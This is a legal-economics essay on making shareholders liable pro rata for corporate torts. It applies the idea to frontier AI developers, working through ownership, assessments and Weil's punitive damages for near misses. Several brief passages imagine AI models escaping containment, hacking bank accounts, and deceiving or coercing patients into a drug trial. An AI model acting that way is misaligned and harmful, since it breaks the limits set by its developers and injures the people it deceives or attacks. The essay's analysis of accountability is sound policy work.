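Hansmann and Kraakman warn that a parent company liable only for wholly owned subsidiaries could escape liability by selling 5% of each. They expect the same problem with any other ownership threshold. If the law covered every holding above 50%, a parent could keep 49% and still control the business, provided the other shareholders were small and scattered.

Neither sale would help a parent under Mendelson's or LoPucki's rule. A parent with 95% of the shares would still control the subsidiary and owe all the excess damages, although it would receive only 95% of the profits. A parent with 49% would usually be liable too, because both rules depend on control rather than a percentage. Mendelson rejects a fixed threshold because one set at 35%, for example, would exempt a shareholder who dominated the board with 34%, and might impose liability on one with 36% in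 a company where someone else held the other 64%.

A flexible test makes liability hard to predict. In 1990 a federal appeals court held in the *Fleet Factors* case that a lender able to influence how a borrower handled hazardous waste might have to pay for the cleanup. Banks protested that ordinary loan terms might make them liable, and Congress reversed the rule in 1996. Mendelson considers the control test narrower and easier to predict, because large shareholders can easily find out whether they have control. Investors who own 10% to 30% of a company would still have reason to worry about liability.

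Hansmann and Kraakman's objection is much stronger at the boundary between companies with a controller and companies without one. A parent could distribute all the shares in its chemical subsidiary to its own shareholders. The same investors would still own the company, but nobody would control it, so they would owe nothing for later accidents under either control rule. Under the pro rata rule, they would together owe all the damages the company could not pay.

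LoPucki's rule closes part of this gap. The parent would remain liable for wrongful acts committed while it was in charge, and for later ones if it kept directing the plant by contract. Mendelson's rule would not cover control by contract. Separating the two businesses would also lose the parent whatever it gained by running them together, so it would separate them only if it saved more in liability, which is most likely for the businesses that could do the most harm.

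### Compulsory insurance and minimum capital

The law could keep limited liability for every shareholder and require dangerous companies to carry enough insurance or capital to pay their victims. It is hard to decide how much is enough. New York required taxis to carry insurance when one hit Walkovszky, but taxi companies bought the legal minimum, which Hansmann and Kraakman describe as typically a small fraction of the loss in a serious accident.

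They doubt that regulators could do much better in general. The right amount differs between industries, companies and even ways of making the same product, and it changes with technology. Regulators would probably settle on a minimum that suited the smallest and safest companies in each industry. Mendelson adds that the government usually knows less about a company's risks than the company does. Shareholder liability avoids the problem because nobody has to estimate the harm until it has happened.

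Suppose the law makes the $1 billion company buy $2 billion of cover. If the insurer lowers the premium when the company installs the $20 million safety measure, the measure saves the company $10 million in premiums and $5 million in its own expected losses, which is still less than the measure costs. The law would have to require more than $3 billion of cover for the measure to be worth its cost to the company. If the insurer cannot tell whether the company has installed the measure, the premium stays the same, and no amount of required cover will make the company more willing to install it.

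A capital requirement doesn't depend on an insurer's judgment, but the company would need more than $4 billion of its own capital, four times what it uses now, to have a financial reason to take the same measure. Hansmann and Kraakman consider such a requirement wasteful for many public companies, because diversified shareholders can often bear the risk of a rare disaster more cheaply by keeping the money and paying only if one happens.

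Compulsory insurance also works only if insurers will sell the cover. If they refuse, the requirement in effect bans the activity. The limit of about $500 million mentioned earlier dates from 1990, and Verstein argues that very large amounts of insurance are plainly available today, citing the worldwide market for natural disaster insurance. But insurers have long records of hurricanes and earthquakes and can measure how strong a building is, while they have no such record for a new technology. In *Of Equitable Liability*, Valaquenta (2026) proposes turning limited liability itself into a priced, renewable protection backed by insurers' capital. Shareholders would no longer get this protection for free, but the proposal depends on the same insurers.

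### Hazardous waste after 1976 and 1980

Hansmann and Kraakman think insurance and capital requirements work better alongside owner liability than in place of it. Their example is the American hazardous waste industry, which in the 1970s consisted of many small companies with hardly any capital, a structure that seemed designed to avoid liability. A 1976 federal law required these companies to have minimum assets or liability insurance, and to use expensive equipment, which raised the amount of capital they needed. After 1980, some courts applied the Superfund law to the waste companies' parent companies, lenders and customers as well. By about 1990 the industry had fewer, larger companies with substantial capital.

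The two laws plausibly support each other. A minimum keeps out owners with nothing to lose, and liability gives the remaining owners a reason to care about harm above the minimum. But the example cannot show how much either law contributed. Expensive equipment alone would favour large companies, and the evidence, an unpublished 1991 study by M. Lange, describes the companies' size and funding rather than how much waste they spilled. Hansmann and Kraakman say another scholar was mistaken to conclude that Superfund liability made companies smaller.

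Waste companies also kept forming subsidiaries, because a parent might still escape liability. The *Bestfoods* decision later made that easier. The parent in that case controlled its subsidiary's finances and shared managers with it, and one of the parent's employees was active in the subsidiary's environmental matters. The Court treated most of this as normal for a parent and not enough to make it liable. Mendelson's rule would have made the parent liable because it owned all the shares.

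### Making states answer for their companies

Verstein would make the state that incorporated a company liable, rather than its investors, so Delaware would pay tort victims when a Delaware company could not. Delaware earns about $2 billion a year from incorporating companies, partly by offering their owners protection at the expense of victims who mostly live elsewhere. If it had to pay those victims, it would have a reason to charge dangerous companies higher fees, make them buy insurance, require yearly audits of their risks, or make their shareholders contribute. There are precedents, such as an international treaty that requires the country that launches a private satellite to pay for the damage if it crashes to Earth and harms someone.

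This scheme resembles compulsory insurance with the state as insurer, and the state would have the same difficulty judging each company's risks. It would at least lose its own money when it judged badly. But owners would have no more reason to take care than they do now until the state changed its rules. States are unlikely to volunteer, so Congress would probably have to impose the scheme, and companies incorporated abroad would need a different one.

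Verstein expects most claims to come from small businesses, such as a petrol station that closes without cleaning up its site, and calculates that a $1 billion claim would cost Delaware about $1,000 per resident. The $9 billion that each of the three companies above left unpaid would cost about $8,800 per resident, and the total is more than four years of the state's income from incorporations.

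## What investors in frontier AI developers would owe

Anthropic is a Delaware company, so under Verstein's scheme the state would pay whatever Anthropic could not. Suppose one of its AI models does $5 trillion of harm and the company can pay $200 billion. The other $4.8 trillion would come to about $4.7 million for each resident of Delaware. Under the pro rata rule, Anthropic's shareholders, including Amazon and Google, would owe that money instead. Hansmann and Kraakman never discussed companies like this one, so applying their rule here requires assumptions about the harm, the assets that survive it and the courts.

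### Who owns the developers

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Amazon then held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, according to Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (2026). *Anthropic IPO* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) puts the seven founders' combined holding at 12.6%. According to Anthropic (2026), the public offering covered 1.127 billion shares, roughly 8% of the total, and the company also sold 313 million shares to seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft.

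Staff, venture capital funds and other early investors own most of the remaining half. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* that no venture firm has more than 5%. Foreign states own some of the early investors. Singapore's GIC is one of Anthropic's largest investors, according to CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026), and Fitzgerald (2026) describes the gains of MGX in *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO*.

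OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is still private and is controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. After a restructuring in October 2025, the Foundation held about 26% and Microsoft about 27%, according to Pritchard's *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (2026). OpenAI then announced $50 billion of new investment from Amazon and $30 billion each from SoftBank and Nvidia, which valued the company at $730 billion before the new money (*Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). That round alone would have reduced the two older stakes to about 23% each. Amazon's stake is roughly 5%, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI* (2026).

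At Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, AI is one business among several. The founders of Alphabet and Meta control most of the votes through special shares, but funds and other outside investors own most of the equity. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which owns xAI and went public in the summer of 2026. Victims of these companies' models might also be able to claim against a profitable advertising or rocket business. Under limited liability, the companies could prevent this by putting their AI work in a separate subsidiary.

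Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia own shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, sees such stakes as a hedge in case the technology companies' own AI work fails. Under the pro rata rule, a company that hedged this way would be exposed to liability for accidents at several developers.

### A $10,000 holding in Anthropic

At the end of its first day of trading, Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion. An investor with $10,000 of its shares would owe

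$10,000 ÷ $1.75 trillion × ($5 trillion − $200 billion) ≈ $27,400.

She would also lose the $10,000. The damages are about 2.9 times the company's value. Hansmann and Kraakman thought a catastrophic judgment was unlikely to exceed five times a company's value.

The result depends on which shares count. The $1.75 trillion is a fully diluted value, which includes shares that staff and noteholders may receive later. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, found that a single price range before the offering had led to reported valuations from $968 billion to $1.405 trillion, mostly because of differences in which shares were counted. Anthropic has issued about 13.4 billion shares, worth about $1.3 trillion at the first day's closing price. If only the owners of issued shares are liable, the owner of the $10,000 holding owes about $36,800. A statute would have to specify beforehand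 which shares count, since the choice changes every shareholder's bill by a third.

### Market value before and after a disaster

Much of Anthropic's market value could vanish in a disaster on this scale, because customers and staff might leave and the government might bar the company from running its models. Most of the computers it uses belong to other companies. Victims could therefore collect little of the $1.75 trillion unless the business survived well enough to sell new shares.

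Cash is the more dependable part. Anthropic had $131.65 billion in cash and securities at the end of June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s June Share Price Supports an Implied Value Near $998 Billion* (2026). Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from its November share sales. The assumption that victims could collect $200 billion is therefore plausible for an accident soon after the offering, but only if the company has not spent the money and other creditors don't take it.

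The table shows what the $10,000 holding would owe under different assumptions, using the fully diluted value.

| Damages | No assets left for victims | $200 billion left | Full $1.75 trillion left |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $5,700 | $4,600 | $0 |
| $2 trillion | $11,400 | $10,300 | $1,400 |
| $5 trillion | $28,600 | $27,400 | $18,600 |
| $10 trillion | $57,100 | $56,000 | $47,100 |

After a $1 trillion judgment against Anthropic, an investor might owe $4,600 on top of losing her shares, even though she would expect to lose only the shares if she compared the judgment with the company's market value. For the larger judgments, what she owes depends much more on the size of the damages than on whether the company has $200 billion left or nothing.

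Shareholders still have a reason to want safety under limited liability, because the disaster would cost them $1.75 trillion in market value, even though victims would receive only $200 billion of it. A precaution that cut the yearly chance of the disaster by a tenth of a percentage point would therefore be worth $1.75 billion a year to them, compared with $6.55 billion under the pro rata rule. Anthropic's owners are underdeterred, but far less than comparing the company's cash with the harm would suggest.

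The $6.55 billion could even be too high, because it includes profits that Anthropic would lose after a disaster, and some of those would go to rival developers. Shareholders would bear that part of the loss but society would not, so shareholders would want slightly too much safety.

### Which owners could pay

The next table divides the $4.8 trillion among the owners of Anthropic's issued shares.

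| Owner | Fraction of shares | Assessment | Prospects of collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% | $701 billion | Good, though perhaps not in full |
| Google | 13.4% | $643 billion | Good, though perhaps not in full |
| Seven founders | 12.6% | $605 billion | Very poor |
| Buyers in the public offering | About 8% | About $400 billion | Good from funds, mixed from individuals |
| Six other technology companies (new shares only) | About 1.4% | About $69 billion | Mostly good |
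| Staff, venture funds, foreign states and others | About half | About $2.4 trillion | Mixed |

Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, so its assessment would be nearly forty times what it put in. If Amazon could not pay in full, its own shareholders, many of them pension and index funds, would owe the rest.

Each founder has shares worth about $20 billion and would owe about $86 billion after a disaster, when the shares would be worth almost nothing. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that each also sold about $280 million of shares in the offering, or 0.3% of the assessment. The founders have pledged 80% of their Anthropic shares to charity, though the pledges are not legally binding. A charity that kept the shares would take over the liability and, like the founders, might have little else to pay with. If it sold them to pension funds, victims would have a better chance of being paid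 than if the founders still held them.

The OpenAI Foundation has the same weakness on a larger scale. Its interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). A disaster that bankrupted OpenAI would destroy most of that value, and the debt could not pass to the Foundation's shareholders because a nonprofit has none. Nearly a quarter of any assessment on OpenAI's owners might therefore go unpaid. The Foundation could reduce this shortfall by selling shares and investing the money elsewhere.

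Venture funds are usually limited partnerships, and Hansmann and Kraakman would extend their rule to those. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that one firm, Iconiq, holds a stake worth more than $26 billion, which would bring an assessment of roughly $100 billion. The investors in the firm's funds, typically pension funds, universities and wealthy families, would owe whatever the funds could not pay. Venture funds often distribute shares to their investors after a company goes public, and those investors would then owe the assessment directly.

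A small investor who owns Anthropic through an index fund would probably never receive a bill, because the fund could pay by selling other investments. A fund with 1% of its assets in Anthropic would lose that 1% and owe another 2.7% to 3.7%, depending on the share count. Someone with $100,000 in the fund would therefore lose $3,700 to $4,700 in all.

Collecting from GIC and MGX, which are state funds, would be harder. American courts can generally hear claims about a foreign state's commercial investments, but the law limits which of that state's property they may seize. State funds that invest widely in the United States would still have a reason to pay, since refusing could put their other investments at risk.

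If Amazon and Google paid in full, the founders paid nothing and victims collected half of what everyone else owed, victims would recover about $2.8 trillion, or 58% of the excess damages. If only Amazon and Google paid, victims would recover $1.3 trillion. Both figures assume the two companies could raise the money, and both are several times the $200 billion that victims would collect under limited liability.

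### Owners who cannot vote

Amazon and Google hold only non-voting shares in Anthropic. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two special classes of stock that carry voting power. A company owned by the founders holds one share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, holds stock that lets it elect a majority of the directors. Neither class has a right to profits, so a rule that divided damages by economic stake would assign no damages to either class.

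This makes Mendelson's rule a poor fit. A court might decide that the founders, the trust, or both had the capacity to control Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the terms as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Whichever the court chose, victims would collect only a tiny fraction of $4.8 trillion. At OpenAI, the likely controller is a foundation whose wealth consists largely of OpenAI shares. For both companies, the pro rata rule would collect far more, because the richest owners have large stakes but no control.

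Amazon and Google could still influence Anthropic through their contracts. Zinner notes that suppliers have rights over when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it misses its rent, though these rights are not evidence that any supplier has pressured the company. A supplier facing a $700 billion assessment might refuse to rent chips to Anthropic unless the company tested its models more thoroughly. Under LoPucki's rule, a supplier that used its contracts to run the company would owe all the excess damages.

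### Amazon's notes

Amazon also holds notes, a form of loan that it can exchange for more Anthropic shares. Lichtenberg reports that converting all of them would raise Amazon's stake from 14.6% to 23.6%. Its assessment would then rise from $701 billion to about $1.13 trillion. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reports that the notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, compared with an offering price of $83. Their value therefore moves almost exactly as if Amazon already owned the shares, and Mowshowitz treats them as effectively converted.

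Hansmann and Kraakman would count convertible debt as shares when a company seems to have used it to escape liability. Amazon bought Anthropic's convertible notes in 2023 and 2024, when there was no shareholder liability to escape, so a test based on motive would probably not count them as shares. Amazon would then have a lender's claim on Anthropic's remaining assets. The better test here is whether a note is almost certain to become shares unless the company fails. If it is, its owner receives a shareholder's profits and should owe the same assessment.

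Without such a test, the rule would give noteholders a reason to delay converting their notes into shares. The notes can convert only while Amazon's stake is at or below 12%, and Amazon chose not to waive this cap for the offering. If conversion added $430 billion to a possible assessment, Amazon would have a strong reason to keep the cap and remain a lender for as long as it could.

### Computing contracts

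Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $900 billion in the coming years, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Zinner reports that $70.7 billion of this falls due within a year. Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion between 2026 and 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion between 2026 and 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. After a disaster, these suppliers might not be able to claim everything, because they could rent the computers to someone else. But even a modest fraction would be large compared with $200 billion.

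Suppose the suppliers prove claims of $400 billion, slightly less than the $417 billion of future leases reported in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026). If the suppliers have no collateral, they share the $200 billion with the victims under the existing order of payment, and victims receive about $185 billion. Under Hansmann and Kraakman's order, which puts contract creditors first, the suppliers take all $200 billion and the shareholders owe the full $5 trillion. If victims collect half of what shareholders owe under either order, they receive about $93 billion less under Hansmann and Kraakman's, a difference of less than 2% of the harm. If they collect nothing from shareholders, they lose the $185 billion.

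The change would matter more to the suppliers, some of whom are also shareholders. Google could collect billions from the failed company as its landlord while disputing what it owed the victims as an owner. A court could prevent this by paying the victims what the company owed Google and reducing Google's assessment by the same amount. Hansmann and Kraakman would apply their order of priority only to credit extended after the rule took effect, so contracts that Anthropic has already signed would keep their present rank, some until the mid-2030s.

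### Which shareholders owe after an AI disaster

Suppose attackers use a model to shut down several power grids on a Monday, and the developer's records immediately show that its model wrote the software they used. The managers then know that claims are highly probable so, much as in the gas leak example, the people who held shares that day owe any damages the developer can't pay.

The damage from a stolen model may come years after the theft. A theft in 2027 might lead to an epidemic in 2029 that investigators trace to the model only in 2031. The liability date would probably fall in 2031, so people who held shares in 2027, when managers neglected security, would owe nothing if they had sold them by then. As with the dust, the rule depends on buyers paying less for shares in a developer whose security looks weak.

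Developers also test their own models for dangerous abilities, and under the information-based rule shareholders could escape liability by selling after a test reveals a danger. Suppose a test in March shows that a model already on sale can help people attack power grids, and an attack follows in September. In March the managers know of the danger, but the liability date has not arrived because claims are not yet highly probable. Staff who know the result own a large part of the company. Insider trading law forbids them to sell while the result is secret, but once the company publishes it, any shareholder can sell to someone from whom victims could not collect. An earlier trigger would close this gap, but it would also make people liable for every alarming test result that later proved relevant.

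### When the developer itself is liable

Shareholders owe nothing unless a court first holds the developer liable, and American law on this is unsettled. van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, explain that the ordinary duty to take reasonable care already applies to developers. They give three cases in which a developer might plausibly be liable:

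- During testing, researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, and it escapes through a flaw in the company's containment.
- A user tells a model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts.
- A company releases a model without checking it for misuse, and a criminal uses it to build a worm.

In all three, the victims must show that the company was careless. They must also trace their loss to a particular model, which may be impossible if they never learn that AI was involved. Victims of the criminal's worm face a further difficulty, because courts often excuse a defendant when someone else's misuse was unforeseeable. AI companies' public warnings about misuse weaken that defence. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, and states may differ in how they treat AI developers.

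Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove carelessness. Courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as storing explosives in a town, and van der Merwe and colleagues think that developing frontier AI could conceivably qualify. They add that courts rarely extend strict liability to new activities and usually decline to apply it to objects that have left the manufacturer's control. Victims might also sue under product liability, but as of 2024 most courts that had considered the question did not treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical one.

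Judges also sometimes limit liability that they regard as "enormous" or "indeterminate". If a court reduced the damages in the Anthropic example from $5 trillion to $1 trillion for this reason, the assessment on the $10,000 holding would fall from $27,400 to $4,600. Under the pro rata rule, shareholders pay only what a court awards, so they would not pay for any harm that tort law leaves uncompensated.

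### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published a model state law on harms from AI. Tsalidis (2026), in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, argues that a single failure could do more damage than any victim, user company or insurer could absorb. The bill itself, Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, would declare frontier AI development abnormally dangerous and make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. It defines such harm as at least one of the following:

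- the deaths of 100 people;
- substantial injury or illness to 500 people;
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months.

A developer could not avoid liability by arguing that its model had acted autonomously, or by using contracts to shift it to customers. If several frontier developers had contributed to a model, victims could collect their full damages from any of them. A company that published its model for others to download would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes the model caused in the next five years. This would make it harder for developers to escape liability by letting small firms adapt and sell their models.

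The bill does not reach ordinary shareholders. It covers a parent company only if the parent has "day-to-day managerial authority" over the development, training, evaluation or release of models, and it expressly excludes passive investors and lenders. Alphabet would probably be liable for Google's models. Amazon would not be liable for Anthropic's, and the OpenAI Foundation might escape liability because choosing directors is not day-to-day management. Like the test in *Bestfoods*, this one gives a parent a reason to leave safety decisions to its subsidiary.

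Suppliers could face a similar problem. The bill exempts cloud providers that do not "materially shape" a model's design, testing or release. A provider that demanded better testing might fear losing that exemption, even though the bill imposes liability only on developers and those with managerial authority over them.

The bill also requires no insurance or minimum capital. In the Anthropic example, victims could win a $5 trillion judgment much more easily under the bill, but they would still have only $200 billion to collect. The pro rata rule would let them collect from shareholders, but only after they had won. The two would work better together, although strict liability would make shareholders pay even when the developer had taken every reasonable precaution.

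### Dearer capital for riskier developers

If a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing the $4.8 trillion of excess damages, and victims can win and collect everything, its shareholders' expected liability is $48 billion a year. That is 2.7% of Anthropic's assumed value, so shareholders would want at least that much extra return each year. It is also more than two-thirds of a year's revenue at the rate Mowshowitz reports for the third quarter of 2026. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected liability is $4.8 billion a year, or 0.27% of the value. A developer that investors believed to be ten times safer could therefore raise money much more cheaply.

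LoPucki argues that limited liability puts companies that can pay for the harm they cause at a competitive disadvantage. Among AI developers, limited liability favours whoever spends least on security and testing.

The pro rata rule would reverse this only if investors could tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk. They have no record of such disasters to learn from, and a developer's safety claims are hard to check. If investors charged every developer the same premium, the rule would slow the whole industry without rewarding precautions. Developers would then have good reason to pay for credible outside inspections, though investors might take years to learn which inspections to trust.

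A general slowdown would also have drawbacks. A new medicine or scientific discovery made with AI may benefit people who never pay the developer. If shareholders must pay for all the harm but receive only part of the benefit, they may reject projects that are worth the risk. That is a reason to subsidise useful research directly, but a legislature might adopt the liability without the subsidy.

Suppliers might also stop buying shares in AI developers, since they can profit from AI through rent and interest instead. Broadcom already supplies Anthropic with equipment, offers to finance it, and bought about $1 billion of its shares in November 2026. After the disaster in the example, Broadcom would be assessed about $4.3 billion on those shares, but nothing on a loan. If suppliers stopped buying shares, Anthropic would lose some of the owners best able to pay, and more of its money would come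 from creditors.

Foreign state funds might replace investors such as Amazon. If the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 1%, Amazon's stake carries an expected assessment of about $7 billion a year. A fund that never expected to pay assessments wouldn't count that cost, so both it and Amazon could gain from a sale. But the stake is worth about $161 billion at the offering price, and few foreign investors could buy several stakes of that size without wanting a large discount.

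Whole projects could also move abroad. A state-owned developer has no private shareholders to charge and may have no share price to protect. If it published its models for anyone to download, people could use them in the United States without the developer doing business there. The exclusion LoPucki proposes would not deter such a developer, though it could deter one that needs American customers. Lichtenberg reports that about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A foreign competitor that relied on the same marketplaces would lose a great deal of revenue if the law required the marketplaces to drop developers whose owners refused to pay.

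An American developer could be thinly funded even though training costs billions of dollars, because it can rent its computers, and their owner can rent them to someone else if it fails. Hansmann and Kraakman's objection that high rollers could not finance specialised equipment is therefore weaker here than for a chemical plant. A small group with few other assets could borrow money, spend it on rented computing, and have almost nothing left for victims. Anthropic does not fit this description, since Mowshowitz calculates that it still had about $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised before going public. Compulsory insurance or a minimum amount of capital would matter most for newer developers that spend their money as fast as they raise it.

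## Harms too large for any shareholder to pay for

Even owners as rich as Amazon and Google could not pay for the worst disasters that people fear from AI. Under limited liability, a company's owners count only min(H, A), the smaller of the harm and the company's assets. Under the pro rata rule they count

min(H, A + W),

where W is the wealth that victims can collect from shareholders. This raises the ceiling on deterrence but does not remove it.

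Suppose a developer has $1 trillion in assets, its shareholders could pay another $9 trillion, and one of its models has a 0.1% chance of causing $100 trillion of harm. The expected loss to society is $100 billion, of which the owners would bear $1 billion under limited liability and $10 billion under the pro rata rule. Under the pro rata rule, a precaution that halved the risk would be worth $50 billion to society but only $5 billion to the owners, so they would reject it if it cost $6 billion.

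For smaller disasters, the additional wealth that unlimited liability puts at risk may be enough to encourage caution. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan 2026) compares two releases of a model, one with a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage and the other with a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, a developer with less than $1 trillion has no financial reason to prefer the safer release, because it loses everything in either disaster. Owners who could lose $10 trillion would expect to lose $10 billion from the safer release and $50 billion from the riskier one.

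Ramakrishnan prefers negligence for such cases because it gives a stronger incentive to take care, but the same ceiling limits that incentive. In the $100 trillion disaster, the owners could still lose at most $10 billion under a negligence rule.

A developer that has already caused a disaster may also "gamble for resurrection", as Ramakrishnan puts it. If it expects the judgment to bankrupt it, another disaster costs it nothing more, while a large enough profit might save it. Under the pro rata rule, another disaster would cost the shareholders more, but only until their own wealth ran out.

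### When the disaster also ruins the shareholders

A pandemic or a long failure of the power grid, unlike a chemical leak, would lower the value of nearly everything the shareholders own. They would also have to sell investments all at once to pay their assessments, which would push prices down further. If W fell from $9 trillion to $3 trillion, victims of the $100 trillion disaster would collect at most $4 trillion.

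The shareholders still lose $9 trillion of other wealth, partly through the crash and partly through assessments. An owner with enough influence to make the developer safer should count both. But the share price reflects only the assessments and the loss of the shares themselves, because an investor suffers the crash whether or not she owns shares in the developer. The price would therefore include an expected loss of about $4 billion instead of $10 billion. Cautious investors might demand a larger discount, since assessments are hardest to pay when their other assets have also lost value.

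Investors might also expect the government to rescue them. If assessments threatened to ruin pension funds, Congress could reduce or pay the bills. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* lists this expectation, known as charity hazard, as one reason companies take too little care.

### Extinction

If a disaster killed everyone, no victim could sue and no court could hear the case, so liability would be zero no matter how rich the shareholders had been. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil adds that a catastrophe could leave survivors but no functioning legal system.

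Shareholders would also die in an extinction, so they have some reason to prevent one, but much less than the world as a whole. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil imagines a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. Its expected gain is $50 billion. American regulators value preventing a death at roughly $10 million, so eight billion deaths would be a loss of $80,000 trillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of that is an expected loss of $80 billion. The project's expected harm to the world exceeds its expected gain, even without counting future generations.

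The share price would not reflect this cost. Selling the shares protects nobody against extinction, because every other investment would be worthless too.

### Investors who do not believe in the risk

Liability affects a share price only to the extent that investors believe the disaster could happen. If they put the chance of a $10 trillion disaster at 0.001% when it is really 0.1%, they price in $100 million of expected liability instead of $10 billion.

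Investors who underestimate the risk are likely to own many of the shares, because they will pay the most for them. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, similarly argues that the most successful developers are probably those that most underestimate the risk. More worried investors can bet against the shares, but they may lose money for years before events prove them right.

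Weil and Trout would both require insurance, which replaces an uncertain future cost with a premium that the developer must pay now. The insurer has its own money at stake and usually has less reason than the developer to be optimistic. But Weil said on AXRP that he understood current policies to cover about $10 billion at most. For a 0.1% risk, an insurer charging only for expected losses would charge $10 million for that much cover, while the expected harm is $100 billion.

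Trout would also cap liability, as American law does for nuclear power. Trout argues that a cap far above, say, $200 billion would lead developers to cut back on development rather than take more care. If so, putting most of the $10 trillion in the example at stake would lead to no extra precautions. However, Trout gives no evidence for the $200 billion figure, and cutting back is the right response when a project's expected harm exceeds its benefits. Weil objects that a cap makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims.

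### Weil's punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) proposes charging developers in advance for harms that nobody could pay for afterward. Courts would award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation for the victim's own injury, after a near miss. A near miss is a harm small enough to be compensated that reveals a risk of a far larger one. Weil describes this as pulling the expected liability forward into cases where victims can collect.

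In Weil's main example, an AI system has to recruit patients for a trial of a risky drug. It cannot find enough honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some become seriously ill. The developer did not intend this, and could not have been confident beforehand that any misbehavior would be this limited.

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each victim's award:

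punitive damages = N × (C<sub>P</sub> ÷ C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> ÷ E<sub>A</sub>).

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate. C<sub>P</sub> is the victim's own compensation, and C<sub>T</sub> is all the compensable harm the system was expected to cause. E<sub>P</sub> measures how much precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, and E<sub>A</sub> is the average of that measure across all compensable harms. If safeguards that halve the expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, E<sub>P</sub> is 1. If they reduce that risk by 10%, E<sub>P</sub> is 0.2.

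In the $100 trillion example, N is $100 billion. Suppose the model also has a 1% chance of a near miss that does $1 billion of harm, so C<sub>T</sub> is $10 million. If the near miss happens, its victims receive $1 billion in compensation, which is 100 times C<sub>T</sub>. With the last fraction equal to 1, punitive damages are $10 trillion. The developer has a 1% chance of owing this sum, so its expected payment is $100 billion, the full expected harm of the catastrophe.

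This works only if C<sub>T</sub> is the harm expected beforehand. Weil also describes estimating it from the harm the system has actually done. With that estimate, the award would be $100 billion, and the developer would expect to pay only $1 billion.

### How shareholder liability could support the scheme

A developer with $1 trillion cannot pay a $10 trillion award. With its shareholders' $9 trillion it just can, if the near miss itself does little harm. The size of the award depends on how common near misses are:

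| Chance of a near miss | Near misses per catastrophe | Award needed | Can the company pay alone? | Can it pay with its shareholders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | $100 trillion | No | No |
| 1% | 10 | $10 trillion | No | Just |
| 10% | 100 | $1 trillion | Just | Yes |

Weil writes that if there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harms 1,000 times as large as the insurable maximum, but that ten near misses per catastrophe would probably be too few. In this example, ten would be enough if shareholders were liable.

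Courts and the stock market also keep working after a near miss, so W does not shrink when victims need it. The same method can charge for a risk of extinction, because people are still alive after a near miss to collect the award. If the project with $80 billion of expected deaths also had a 1% chance of a near miss, the award would be $8 trillion.

But an investor with $10,000 of shares in the $1 trillion company would owe $90,000 for a disaster that never happened. Courts might refuse to enforce such bills, or reduce them so much that they would deter little. If a few hundred patients shared the $10 trillion, each would receive tens of billions of dollars. Weil suggests diverting part of the money to a fund for AI safety.

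American law would also have to change. Punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far they may exceed compensation. Here the ratio would be 10,000 to one. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* adds that there is no precedent for basing punitive damages on harms that could have happened but did not. Weil therefore thinks legislation is more likely to succeed than asking courts to change the rules.

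### Estimating the risk, and hiding it

Juries would have to estimate N. Weil proposes that experts test whether a model could follow each known path to catastrophe, and how likely it would be to. They would judge the risk as a reasonable developer should have seen it before release. In a commentary for LawAI, a research institute, Weil concedes that this is a formidable challenge but argues that every policy on AI risk depends on an estimate of this kind.

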